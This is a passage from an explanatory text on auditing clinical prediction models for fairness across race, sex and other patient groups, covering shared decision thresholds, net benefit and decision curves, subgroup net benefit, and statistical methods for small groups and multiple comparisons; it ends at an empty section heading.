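Researchers have argued most about operating points for chest radiographs. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) recounts the history. In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that underdiagnosis, in which a model declares a sick patient free of any finding, was more common among patients who were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. In one dataset, the underdiagnosis rate differed by 12 percentage points between groups defined by race and sex.

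Critics replied that the groups also differed in disease prevalence, label quality and other ways that could produce such gaps. In 2023, Glocker and colleagues found that a model's ROC curves were similar across race groups, but its error rates at a common threshold differed. Some of the gaps narrowed when they resampled the test patients to balance race, age and prevalence. On this account, much of the underdiagnosis gap could come from applying one threshold to groups with different score distributions, without the model being worse at reading any group's images.

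These studies covered only a few models. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117, one for each pairing of nine publicly available image encoders (neural networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) with 13 findings, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. Each was a simple regression model trained on the encoder's output. For each model, they used the same threshold for all patients, set so that the model caught 80% of the validation images with the finding.

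Two of the datasets record race: MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, and CheXpert, from Stanford. Lotfinia and colleagues compared White, Black and Asian patients within each hospital. They also included Hispanic patients in Boston, but the Stanford test set had none. They defined the gap as the difference between the best and the worst group.

Like ABROCA, such a gap is above zero by chance even if the model works equally well for everyone. The study estimated the effect of chance by drawing 1,000 new sets of test patients at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping all of a patient's images together. In each new set, each group's original result was subtracted from its new one. This removed any real difference between the groups, so the remaining spread showed how large a gap chance alone would create. The study then corrected for the number of models tested.

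| Race gaps within each hospital | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUROC gap | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| AUROC gap expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| AUROC gap needed for significance | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Models with a significant AUROC gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positive rate | 11.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Gap in false positive rate expected by chance | 3.8 points | 2.9 points |
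| Models with a significant gap in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |

The median model in Boston therefore raised 12 more false alarms per 100 radiographs without the finding in the worst race group than in the best, and the median model at Stanford raised 6 more. Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings, as expected if their scores were lower overall. Among Boston patients under 40, the models typically flagged 13% of Hispanic patients' radiographs without the finding and 50% of those with it, compared with 28% and 70% for White patients.

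Treating images from the same patient as independent greatly overstated the number of significant gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled race at random among patients, so that no real gap could exist, yet 52% of the gaps in false positives were still significant at the 5% level when the test treated every image as independent. Resampling whole patients reduced this to 5%. Pooling patients from the two hospitals was also misleading, because the race groups came from the hospitals in different proportions. In the pooled data, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race gap in AUROC, but none did within either hospital.

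The gap in false positive rate persisted in 88 models when Lotfinia and colleagues compared only patients of similar age, in the same hospital, with the same type of radiograph. It also appeared with 22 encoders that they trained themselves, some on equal numbers of images from each race category, and with an untrained encoder. Unbalanced data in the encoder's training are therefore unlikely to be the main cause. However, most of the gaps between insurance groups were no longer significant when they compared patients within age bands.

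#### What the result leaves uncertain

The evidence that the models rank all race groups equally well is weaker than the zeros in the table suggest. In the typical Boston model, an AUROC gap had to exceed 0.082 to be significant, even before the correction for multiple tests. The median gap there was 0.060, which is larger than the 0.05 tolerance in Adisa's readmission audit. Lotfinia and colleagues also tested the method by adding random noise to one group's scores. When the noise produced a typical AUROC gap of 0.042, the difference was significant only 25% of the time. With a typical gap of 0.078, it was significant 64% of the time. They state that a non-significant difference doesn't show equal performance and propose that future studies test whether the AUROCs agree to within a margin fixed in advance.

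They also point out that a significant gap does not show what caused it or mean that the model is unfair. The 117 models share the same test patients, and many share an encoder, so the 107 significant results are not independent confirmations. Both hospitals that record race are in the United States. Two of the nine encoders had seen many of the test images during their own training, although leaving them out did not change the pattern.

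Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold in each group before retraining a model, but they didn't test any method of changing it or compare a range of thresholds. Each model had one threshold, chosen to catch 80% of findings rather than to suit a particular clinical decision. If the race groups differ mainly by a shift in their scores, a stricter threshold would probably reduce the false positive gaps of 12 and 6 points but could widen the gap in missed findings, as in lung cancer screening.

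## Weighing benefit and harm in each group

A stricter threshold for the chest radiograph models would probably mean fewer false alarms and more missed findings. Whether that is better overall depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed finding. Choosing a decision threshold implies a value for that number, and net benefit uses it to put both kinds of error on one scale.

### Deriving net benefit from the threshold

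Let G be the good that comes from acting on a patient with the outcome and H the harm that comes from acting on a patient without it. For a patient whose risk is exactly at the decision threshold t, the expected good, t × G, equals the expected harm, (1 − t) × H. This is the formula that gave ADNEX its 6% threshold, rearranged as

H ÷ G = t ÷ (1 − t)

At a threshold of 10% this ratio is 1/9. The model's total effect is the true positives times G minus the false positives times H. Dividing by G and by the number of patients gives

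net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t ÷ (1 − t)) ÷ number of patients

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven cases in every 100 patients with no unnecessary action (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019, *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*).

In the worked example, the model finds 70 cases in group A and raises 180 false positives, so A's net benefit at the 10% threshold is 70 − 180/9 = 50 net true positives per 1,000 patients. Group B's is 40 − 45/9 = 35. The difference comes from the 165 group B patients in the third band, whose scores are too low for an alert. Flagging them would add 30 true positives and 135 false positives, raising B's net benefit by 30 − 135/9 = 15.

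### Decision curves for each group

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, wanted a method that accounted for clinical consequences but needed only the data used to test the model. Their decision curve shows the model's net benefit at every threshold and compares it with the net benefit of treating no one and of treating everyone. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero. Treating everyone has a net benefit of prevalence − (1 − prevalence) × t ÷ (1 − t), where t is the threshold. This falls as the threshold rises and reaches zero when the threshold equals the prevalence.

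These are the values for the worked example, per 1,000 patients. Treating everyone gives the same result in both groups because the groups have the same prevalence.

| Threshold | Treat everyone | Model in group A | Model in group B | Loss to group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.6 | 66.3 | 60.5 | 5.8 |
| 10% | 0 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| 20% | −125 | 28.8 | 0 | 28.8 |

Group B's loss grows across the threshold range. At 20%, the model flags nobody in group B, so they fare the same as they would with no model. At a threshold of 3%, just below the range, the model gives 64 in group B, which is worse than the 72 from treating everyone. In group A, the model gives 76. The curve for both groups together would show 70 for the model, so a clinic that looked only at that curve would drop the model for everyone, including group A, which it helps.

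Vickers and colleagues recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable thresholds, and an auditor can apply the same test to each group. They also warn against using the decision curve to choose the threshold, which clinicians have to decide beforehand.

If the usual practice is to treat everyone, one suggestion is to express the result as unnecessary actions avoided. This is the model's gain over treating everyone, divided by the weight of a false positive. At a 5% threshold, using the model is equivalent to avoiding 260 unnecessary actions per 1,000 patients in group A and 150 in group B, with no additional missed cases in either group.

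*Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* recounts a dispute over how much weight to put on separate curves for each group. Kerr and colleagues pointed out that groups can differ in prevalence, spread of risk and thresholds, and warned against reading a group's result off the combined curve. Vickers and colleagues answered that data on single groups are often thin, so the evidence for treating groups differently should be compelling, and an evaluation should start with the whole population. Thin data give a fairness audit reason to interpret small groups' curves cautiously, but hardly justify leaving them out.

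### Why a group with less disease has a lower ceiling

A perfect model flags every patient with the outcome and nobody else. It has no false positives to subtract, so its net benefit equals the prevalence at every threshold. The maximum net benefit is therefore 100 per 1,000 patients in groups A and B, and would be 50 per 1,000 in a third group, C, with 50 outcomes per 1,000 patients.

With group A's sensitivity and false positive rate, the model would find 35 cases in group C and raise 190 false alarms, for a net benefit of 13.9 at the 10% threshold. That is just over a quarter of group A's 50, although the model separates sick from healthy patients equally well in both groups.

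Some analysts therefore divide net benefit by prevalence to get standardized net benefit. This is 50% of the maximum in group A, 35% in group B and 28% in group C, so the correction is only partial. Prevalence also shifts the range of thresholds at which a model is useful. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* examined a model that predicts prolonged opioid use. It found that this range was narrower and lay at higher thresholds among patients who had already taken opioids, in whom prolonged use is more common.

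It is safer to compare the model with the simple policies inside each group. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis* gives figures for SCORE2 at a threshold of 3% for starting cholesterol-lowering drugs:

| Net benefit per 10,000 people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| SCORE2 | 588.5 | 323.5 |
| Treat everyone | 604.5 | 289.1 |
| Difference | −16.0 | +34.4 |

Men have more cardiovascular events than women (about 8.9% against 5.8% over ten years, working back from the second row), so almost any sensible policy has a higher net benefit among men. The much higher net benefit for men in the first row therefore doesn't show that SCORE2 serves them better. SCORE2 improves on treating everyone only among women. The paper uses 3% to produce this kind of conflict, and suggests that poor calibration in men may explain the result for men, since a well-calibrated model should never do worse than treating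 everyone.

### Subgroup net benefit

Net benefit starts from zero in every group, whatever the group's health. A hospital that treated no one would score zero for all its patients, even though the policy would hurt most where disease is most common. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, which appeared in the journal *Epidemiology* in December 2025, put the starting point back in:

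subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ × net benefit

λ is the share of the harm that treatment removes for a patient with the outcome. The estimate comes from the relative risk reduction in trials, so a programme that prevents 58% of diabetes cases has a λ of 0.58. The group's overall score is 1 if nobody in it bears any burden from the disease, and 0 if everybody has the disease and goes untreated.

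If treatment prevents half the harm, the subgroup net benefit at a 10% threshold is 925 per 1,000 in group A, 917.5 in group B and 957 in group C. Group C benefits least from the model but still ends up best off, because it began with half as much disease. Subgroup net benefit shows how well off a group is afterwards, while the other measure shows how much the model helps the group.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried this on 477,558 UK Biobank volunteers, using models that predict type 2 diabetes within five years. People with a predicted risk of 15% or more would join a diet and exercise programme. The table gives subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people for a model that uses ethnicity as a predictor.

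| Ethnic group | No one referred | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The model's benefit is eight times as large for Asian as for white volunteers, so it would fail an audit that required equal gains. But the unequal gains narrowed the gap between the two groups by 48 per 10,000 (confidence interval 32 to 66). The gap had been 421 per 10,000, so most of it remained.

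A second version of the model, without ethnicity, underestimated risk in the Asian, Black and other groups, much as the model in the worked example does for group B. Leaving ethnicity out reduced the benefit to Asian volunteers by 32 per 10,000, more than half of their gain from the version that included it. These figures come from only 640 cases of diabetes among Asian volunteers and 320 among Black volunteers. Some researchers oppose using ethnicity as a predictor because it treats a social category as a biological one.

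Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend that developers report subgroup net benefit routinely when they build and test a model.

### When there are not enough places

If resources are unlimited, helping one group takes nothing away from the others. The overall subgroup net benefit is the average over groups, weighted by size, so choosing the best model for each group also raises the overall figure. If the number of treatments is capped, this no longer holds, because each treatment given to one group leaves one fewer for the others.

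The second example from Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues is lung cancer screening. They divided 480,488 UK Biobank volunteers into five equal groups by neighbourhood deprivation. The model estimated each person's risk of lung cancer within six years, and people with a risk of 1.5% or more would get a CT scan. The researchers assumed that screening cuts lung cancer deaths by 20%. With no screening, subgroup net benefit was 9,975 per 10,000 in the least deprived fifth and 9,933 in the most deprived. Screening added 5.0 in the most deprived fifth and less in the others, so the gap narrowed from 42 to 38.

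At a threshold of 1.5%, the model selected just under 5% of people for a scan. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues then considered having enough scans for only 3% or 1% of people, and tried pairs of thresholds, one for the most deprived fifth and one for everyone else. They kept the pairs that could not be changed to benefit the most deprived fifth without a loss overall, known as a Pareto front. With a 3% cap, moving from one end of the front to the other raised the most deprived fifth's subgroup net benefit by 4.2 per 10,000 and lowered overall net benefit by 0.8. With a 1% cap, the gain was 2.8 and the overall loss was 0.7.

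Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues call the overall differences very small, but they look larger once split by group. The most deprived fifth gains 4.2 per 10,000, which adds 4.2 ÷ 5, or 0.84, to the overall figure. For that figure to fall by 0.8, the other four-fifths must lose about 2 per 10,000 on average. Because they are four times as numerous, their total loss is about twice the total gain. To move all the way along the front, decision makers would have to believe that a gain to the most deprived is worth at least twice as much as the same gain to others. They could also ease the conflict by paying for more scans.

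### Penalizing differences between groups

Before subgroup net benefit, much of the research on fair prediction aimed to make groups more equal in some measure during training. Developers normally train a model to minimize its prediction error, but here they minimize the error plus λ times the difference between groups in that measure. In this formula, λ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to treatment.

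Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested such penalties at ten strengths in 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute. The data came from Stanford's hospitals, a US insurance claims database with over eight million patients, and intensive care records. The outcomes included death in hospital, long stays and readmission. With few exceptions, penalizing differences between groups' predictions for patients with the same outcome, which pushes towards equal error rates, lowered performance in every group. As the penalty grew, AUROC fell and calibration generally worsened, even in the groups that the original model had served badly.

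Penalizing differences in scores between groups, regardless of outcome, had more varied effects. In the Stanford readmission model, one such penalty raised AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. The original model's AUROC was lowest in this group and ranged from 0.71 to 0.80 in the others. But the test set included only about 780 Black patients, of whom about 45 were readmitted, so the improvement may be due to chance.

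Two years later, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, asked whether any of this helps patients. They argue from the derivation of net benefit that the best policy is to treat everyone whose actual risk is above t. One threshold is therefore best for all groups if the model is calibrated in each group and the harms and benefits are the same across groups. If a group's scores are miscalibrated, its best threshold is the score at which its actual risk equals t. In group B that score is about 3%, and using it would raise the group's net benefit from 35 to 50. Forcing error rates to be equal across groups generally moves some groups away from their best threshold.

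Pfohl and colleagues then trained models of ten-year heart attack and stroke risk on insurance records of 5.8 million Americans, and measured net benefit at the statin thresholds of 7.5% and 20%. They compared a simple model, trained on everybody with no fairness penalty, with several alternatives: a separate model for each group, penalties for gaps in AUROC or prediction error, training that concentrated on the worst-served group, and penalties for unequal error rates. Once they corrected each group's threshold for miscalibration, no alternative gave any group more net benefit than the simple model. Before that correction, some alternatives did slightly better because their scores happened to be better calibrated.

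Strong penalties for unequal error rates closed the gaps by distorting the scores, as with the equalized odds version of the statin model. They pulled everyone's score towards the average risk, so the model overestimated risk for healthier people and underestimated it for sicker ones. Net benefit fell in every racial and ethnic group. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the lost net benefit but reopened the gaps in error rates.

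This is good evidence against one family of methods in one clinical setting. About 82% of the patients had not been followed for the full ten years, so the analysis gave extra weight to those who had. Pfohl and colleagues also assumed that the records captured heart attacks and strokes equally well in every group and that everyone who needed statins could get them. They say that when capacity is limited, using the same threshold for every group can leave some groups with more unmet need than others, even if the scores are equally accurate across groups.

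### Levelling down, and the reply

The clinic in the worked example could remove every gap between groups A and B by scoring group A's patients one band too low as well. Both groups would then have a sensitivity of 40% and a net benefit of 35. Group A would have 30 more missed cases per 1,000 patients, and nobody in group B would be better off.

Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down, and it is the main objection to parity as a goal. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues cite work by Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell which found that, in practice, methods for equalizing groups often reduce performance in the better-served group without raising it in the other. Their diabetes study includes a pure case. Referring a random 5% of people to the programme narrowed the gap between white and Asian volunteers by harming both, since nearly all the referrals were unnecessary. (They put the narrowing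 at 25 per 10,000. Their formula gives about 14, and the larger figure seems to leave out the 0.58 for the programme's effect.)

The objection is convincing against one way of closing a gap, but it doesn't show that the gap was acceptable. Although group B is better off with the model than without it, it still loses 15 net true positives per 1,000 because of an error that the developer could correct without harming group A. A hospital that knew this and left the scores unchanged would owe group B's patients a better explanation than that the model helps them too. A gap is harder to judge when it has no easy remedy, for example because doctors have less information about one group. It may still be a reason to collect better data or to offer those patients another route to treatment.

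When places are scarce, moving scans to the most deprived fifth makes some people worse off and others better off, so "levelling down" is also the wrong description. The dispute is then over how much extra weight the worse-off deserve.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose that developers try to raise the lowest subgroup net benefit. Harming a better-off group cannot raise that value, so the objection does not apply. But this goal does not account for poor performance in healthy groups. If the model missed every case in group C, that group's subgroup net benefit would be 950 per 1,000, still above group A's 925, so the lowest value would not change. An auditor therefore needs to know how much each group gains from the model as well as its final subgroup net benefit, and may also need a minimum acceptable performance for every group.

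### What net benefit takes as given

Using a single threshold assumes the same ratio of harm to benefit for everyone it covers. Suppose group B's patients are frailer and an unnecessary action harms them twice as much. The weight of a false positive becomes 2/9, and flagging the 165 patients whose scores are too low would bring a net benefit of 30 − 135 × 2/9 = 0. Group B's loss of 15 would disappear, although the model would still miss the same 60 cases. If only half of those 165 were frail, with the same risk as the rest, the loss would be 7.5. A decision curve allows for uncertainty about the ratio, but each point on it still assumes that all patients in the group share the same one.

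The other assumption concerns the effect of treatment. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by 10% and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. Its benefit equals its harm at a risk of 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by 20%, the two would be equal at a risk of 5%. A treatment that works half as well in one group should therefore have twice the threshold there, unless its harms are also smaller.

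Trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs suggest such differences may be real. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis* cites a meta-analysis in which the drugs cut major vascular events by 28% in men and 15% in women for each unit reduction in LDL cholesterol. A true positive in a man would then prevent nearly twice as much disease as one in a woman. Compared with treating everyone, using SCORE2 loses 16.0 net true positives per 10,000 men, or 4.5 after multiplying by 0.28, and gains 34.4 per 10,000 women, or 5.2 after multiplying by 0.15. SCORE2 is still better overall, but only slightly. If the effect in women were 12%, their weighted gain would be 4.1 and treating everyone would be better.

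The paper recommends reporting the ratio of treatment effects at which the overall conclusion would flip. Here that ratio is 2.16, and the estimated ratio is 1.87. The calculation uses the same 3% threshold for both sexes, which assumes that the drugs' benefits and harms are smaller in women by the same proportion. If the harms were equal in both sexes, a 3% threshold for men would correspond to 5.6% for women, and the comparison would have to be redone with those thresholds.

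## Sampling error, small groups and many comparisons

Every gap described so far was measured in a sample of patients, and another sample from the same hospital would have given a different gap. The Boston sepsis alert flagged 46 of the 77 stays with sepsis among Black patients, a sensitivity of 59.7%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit those data, runs from 49% to 70%. It includes the 63.1% found for White patients, but also values at which the alert would be much worse for Black patients.

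### Precision depends on the number of cases

Sensitivity is calculated only from patients with the outcome. A sensitivity of 40% has a 95% interval of about 31% to 50% when estimated from 100 cases, and about 17% to 69% when estimated from 10. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the Boston stays, so a group needs about 3,000 stays to have 100 cases, and a group of 300 has about 10. In the group of 3,000, the false positive rate is estimated from about 2,900 stays and is precise to within one or two percentage points. An auditor may therefore have a precise estimate of a group's false positive rate but a very imprecise estimate of its sensitivity. Similarly, the precision of a positive predictive value depends on the number of alerts.

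These intervals come from Wilson's formula. For a share p observed in n patients, with z = 1.96,

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable in small groups. One of Al Noman and colleagues' intensive-care models caught 17 of 18 deaths among Black women on Medicare. The textbook interval for that share is 84% to 105%, while Wilson's is 74% to 99%. The same model caught 2 of 5 deaths among Black women with other insurance, for which Wilson's interval is 12% to 77%. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a free toolbox for comparing patient groups, uses Wilson's formula for such shares. For AUROC, it switches to a different method in groups of 50 or fewer, because the usual one gives unreliable intervals there.

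A gap between groups needs its own confidence interval. In the worked example, the sensitivity gap at the 10% threshold is 30 points (70% against 40%, from 100 cases in each group), and its interval runs from about 16 to 42 points. With 10 cases in each group, it would run from −12 to 60, so the model's sensitivity might be higher in group B. Checking whether the two groups' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute, because they can overlap even when the interval for the gap excludes zero. For example, sensitivities of 55% and 40%, each from 100 cases, have overlapping intervals, but the interval for the 15-point gap runs from 1 to 28 points.

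### Why the largest gap is above zero when groups are equal

Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 60% in every group. In any real sample some groups will be lucky and others unlucky, and an auditor who subtracts the worst from the best will find a gap. Its average size depends on the number of groups and the number of cases in each:

| Number of groups | Average gap, 100 cases per group | Average gap, 10 cases per group |
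|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 17 points |
| 4 | 10 points | 31 points |
| 8 | 14 points | 43 points |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarizing differences between groups, including the largest gap, the ratio of best to worst and the average distance from the mean. All six overestimated the differences on average. Chance errors don't cancel out in such summaries, because a group result that is too high and one that is too low both add to the apparent inequality. An attribute with many small groups will therefore tend to look more unequal than one with a few large groups, even if the model is equally fair on both.

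For one of the six summaries, the variance between groups, the size of the error is known:

expected variance of the observed values = true variance + average squared standard error

Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the average squared standard error, a correction statisticians have used since the 1950s to combine studies. Confidence intervals for the corrected figure are harder to get. They usually come from the bootstrap, which resamples people at random, as in the chest radiograph study. In simulations with 100 equally served groups of about 50 people, the 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even with the correction, because each resample adds noise to what is already in the original data. Subtracting both amounts of noise raised coverage to 99.7%. When the groups did differ, coverage was 94.9% with both subtracted and 15.4% with no correction.

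Correcting the intervals can change an audit's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict who earned over $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals suggested that the model's sensitivity varied by race and by age, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero. The smallest age group held 0.1% of the test records. The method estimates how much groups vary overall, so an auditor still needs the separate group results to see which groups the model performs poorly for.

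### Testing a gap against chance

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a sensitivity gap at least as large as the observed one. The analyst takes all patients with the outcome, shuffles their group labels at random, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least that large. In the worked example, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would give a gap of at least 30 percentage points, but if each group had 10 cases, 37% of shuffles would.

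Shuffling treats patients from different groups as interchangeable, which they may not be, even if the model's sensitivity is the same in both. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox reduces this problem by dividing every gap, real or shuffled, by its standard error before comparing them. The recentred bootstrap that Lotfinia and colleagues used on chest radiographs assumes only that the groups have the same value of the measure. For each new sample of patients, it calculates

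chance gap = largest (new value − original value) − smallest (new value − original value)

where each value belongs to one group. Without the subtraction, the resampled gaps couldn't serve as a test, because a best-to-worst gap can't fall below zero.

Both methods need to treat the patient as the unit. The Boston test set held 44,636 radiographs from 11,179 patients, about four each, and a patient with one false positive is more likely to have another. Treating the images as independent roughly halved the estimate of the false positive gap expected by chance, which is why so many tests of false positive rates were significant even after Lotfinia and colleagues had shuffled race among patients. The same mistake made 21% of sensitivity tests and 13% of AUROC tests significant, compared with 6% to 7% when they resampled whole patients.

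Hospital records have the same problem when patients are admitted more than once. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compared sensitivity by race in a diabetes dataset, where one group's sensitivity estimate came from 31 readmissions of only 24 patients.

### Counting the comparisons

An audit of 8 groups on 6 measures at 5 thresholds involves 240 tests. If the model treated every group equally, about 12 tests would still be significant at the 5% level, and at least one almost certainly would be. These chance findings tend to cluster because neighbouring thresholds flag mostly the same patients. One unlucky sample can therefore produce a significant gap at all five thresholds, which an auditor could mistake for five independent confirmations.

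The simplest remedy is to choose a few main comparisons before seeing any results. If a hospital names sensitivity at the threshold it uses as the main measure, the 8 groups need 8 tests, with 0.4 false results expected. The other 232 comparisons can still be reported as exploratory. Choosing which groups to test after looking at the results removes this protection, and Sutariya and Petersen class it with p-hacking (trying analyses until one is significant).

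If many tests remain, the auditor can require stronger evidence for each one. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with 240 tests a p-value must be below about 0.0002. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it misses many real gaps. Holm's version, which the meval toolbox uses, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/240, the next with 0.05/239, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

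False discovery control accepts some false results but limits their expected share among the flagged gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values and looks for the largest one that satisfies

p-value ≤ (its rank ÷ number of tests) × 0.05

The Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. It flags that result and every result ranked before it. Suppose 20 of the 240 tests have a p-value of 0.004 and the rest are much higher. Holm's method flags none of them, because 0.004 is above its first threshold of 0.05/240, or about 0.0002. Benjamini–Hochberg flags all 20, because 0.004 is below 20/240 × 0.05, or about 0.0042.

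The right method for an audit depends on the harm a false result could do. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) distinguish certifying a violation, where a false accusation may have regulatory consequences, from screening for early warnings, where missing a problem is worse than making an extra check. They prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works with their certification test when groups don't overlap, but groups in clinical audits often overlap, since one patient can be a woman, Black and over 65.

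#### Bands for a whole curve

A plot of the sensitivity gap against the threshold usually shows a 95% interval at each point. The chance that all the intervals contain the true gap is lower than 95%, so a reader who picks out the most striking threshold is more likely to be misled by sampling error than the 95% level suggests. A simultaneous confidence band covers the entire true curve with 95% probability, and *Fast and Fair Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Functional Parameters* (2019) notes that these bands are typically wider than the pointwise intervals.

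An auditor can use the bootstrap to build a confidence band that covers the curve at all thresholds at once. For each bootstrap sample of patients, the auditor recalculates the whole curve, divides its distance from the original curve at each threshold by the standard error there, and keeps the largest result. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces 1.96 in the usual interval. With five thresholds it will be at most about 2.6, and usually less because neighbouring thresholds share patients. In the worked example, the interval for the gap at the 5% threshold would widen from 20 ± 11 points to at most 20 ± 14, which still excludes zero.

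### Intersectional groups

Combining 2 sexes, 5 ethnic groups, 4 age bands and 4 types of insurance gives 160 groups. If a test set had 1,000 cases spread evenly among them, each group would have about six. Real cases are spread unevenly, so many groups would have none.

Sutariya and Petersen let the user set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. They compare each group with its opposite instead of with every other group, which greatly reduces the number of tests. However, they define the opposite of "women under 25" as men aged 25 and over. This leaves out young men and older women, so the comparison can't separate the effect of belonging to both categories from the effect of either one. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with all remaining patients, so it leaves no one out.

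*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) shows that even a large dataset can have too few cases to assess small groups reliably. The study compared two models that predict death in intensive care, using about 50,650 admissions, to find groups in which one model ranked patients much better than the other. It specified 158 groups in advance and used a correction that allows for their overlap. Nine groups had a clear difference, but only one, patients with a cardiac diagnosis, had adequate statistical power. Cardiac patients aged 80 or over scored highest on the study's index, which combines the difference between the models with the death rate, but still didn't qualify as a priority. The study measured disagreement between two models within each group, so it did not directly measure gaps between groups, but those comparisons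 would face the same shortage of cases.

Leaving small groups out of an audit makes the statistics easier, but Lum and colleagues object that it can further marginalize people who are already marginalized. As a compromise, *Model-based metrics* (2021) proposes borrowing information from similar patients when auditing clinical models. For example, a statistical model can estimate sensitivity among older Black women partly from their own few cases and partly from older patients, Black patients and women in general. The estimate is steadier, but if the clinical model serves this group unusually badly, borrowing will make the problem look smaller.

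### Letting the data choose the groups

The patients for whom a model performs worst may not share any attribute the auditor listed. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) searched chest radiographs for clusters of similar images. Accuracy was about 90% in most clusters but below 60% in some, and those low-accuracy clusters did not match the patients' recorded sex, age or ethnicity.

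Tree methods search through patient characteristics instead, which gives groups that a clinician can recognize. Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, try every characteristic and every cut-point, such as age above 62. They keep the split with the largest value of

(difference in performance between the two halves)² ÷ variance of that difference

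They then split each half the same way, and finally prune branches that don't hold up in cross-validation. In simulations with 1,000 patients and a model that performed equally well for everyone, their most cautious version found no subgroups in 97.8% of runs. When four groups did differ, it recovered exactly those four in only about 3% of runs.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the search to a model of lung cancer risk, using 48,909 participants in a US screening trial. The search found no subgroups in 70% of 1,000 runs, and they concluded that the model's AUROC did not vary much. The simulations and the minimum group size of 500 are reasons for some caution about that conclusion. If 4% of a group of 500 developed cancer, its AUROC would depend on 20 cases. A search based on AUROC would also miss the problem in the worked example.

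#### The unfairness tree

Neher and Wolfson search for differences in calibration. At each step, their "unfairness tree" works as follows:

1. Line the patients up by one characteristic, such as age, and add up two running totals along the line: the share of all outcomes so far, and the share of all predicted risk so far.
2. Record the largest distance between the two totals.
3. Shuffle the outcomes and predictions 500 times to see how large that distance gets by chance.
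4. Repeat for every characteristic, and choose the one with the smallest p-value if it passes a Bonferroni correction.
5. Split the patients at the cut-point with the largest distance, and start again in each half.

The worked example orders patients by group. Group A has half of all outcomes but 73% of the total predicted risk, and this gap of 23 percentage points would lead to a split between A and B. Because both figures are shares of a total, a model that underestimated everyone's risk by the same proportion would show no gap, so the auditor still has to check overall calibration separately.

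In simulations with no real differences and 1,000 patients, the tree made a split 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When the miscalibration was large, it made a split 94% of the time and found the characteristics responsible in 92% of those cases, but it found them in only 6% when the miscalibration was small. Detection also depends on which test is used. In simulations of a similar method, *FairTree* (2026) found that one permutation test rarely detected poor performance in minority groups, while another usually did.

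Neher and Wolfson then examined six models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, using 30,510 patients from a trial in the early 1990s. The models had similar AUROCs, from 0.78 to 0.82. In most of them, performance varied with age, sex, blood pressure and Killip class, which grades heart failure after a heart attack. One regression model with 17 predictors underestimated risk in a group of 5,013 patients outside the US who had no earlier cardiovascular disease and a long "time to treatment relief". It overestimated risk in a group of 5,993 US patients with milder heart failure and certain types of heart attack.

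When an audit picks out the worst-performing group, part of that group's poor result is due to chance. If eight groups each have 100 cases and a true sensitivity of 60%, the worst will score about 53% on average, but the same group will score about 60% in new patients. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using one part of the data to find groups and another to measure performance in them. Neher and Wolfson kept 20% of their patients for such a check, and many of the patterns appeared again, especially in groups of at least 50. They still call their estimates exploratory, because the Bonferroni correction accounts for multiple comparisons within each split but not across the whole tree.

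### When no gap is significant

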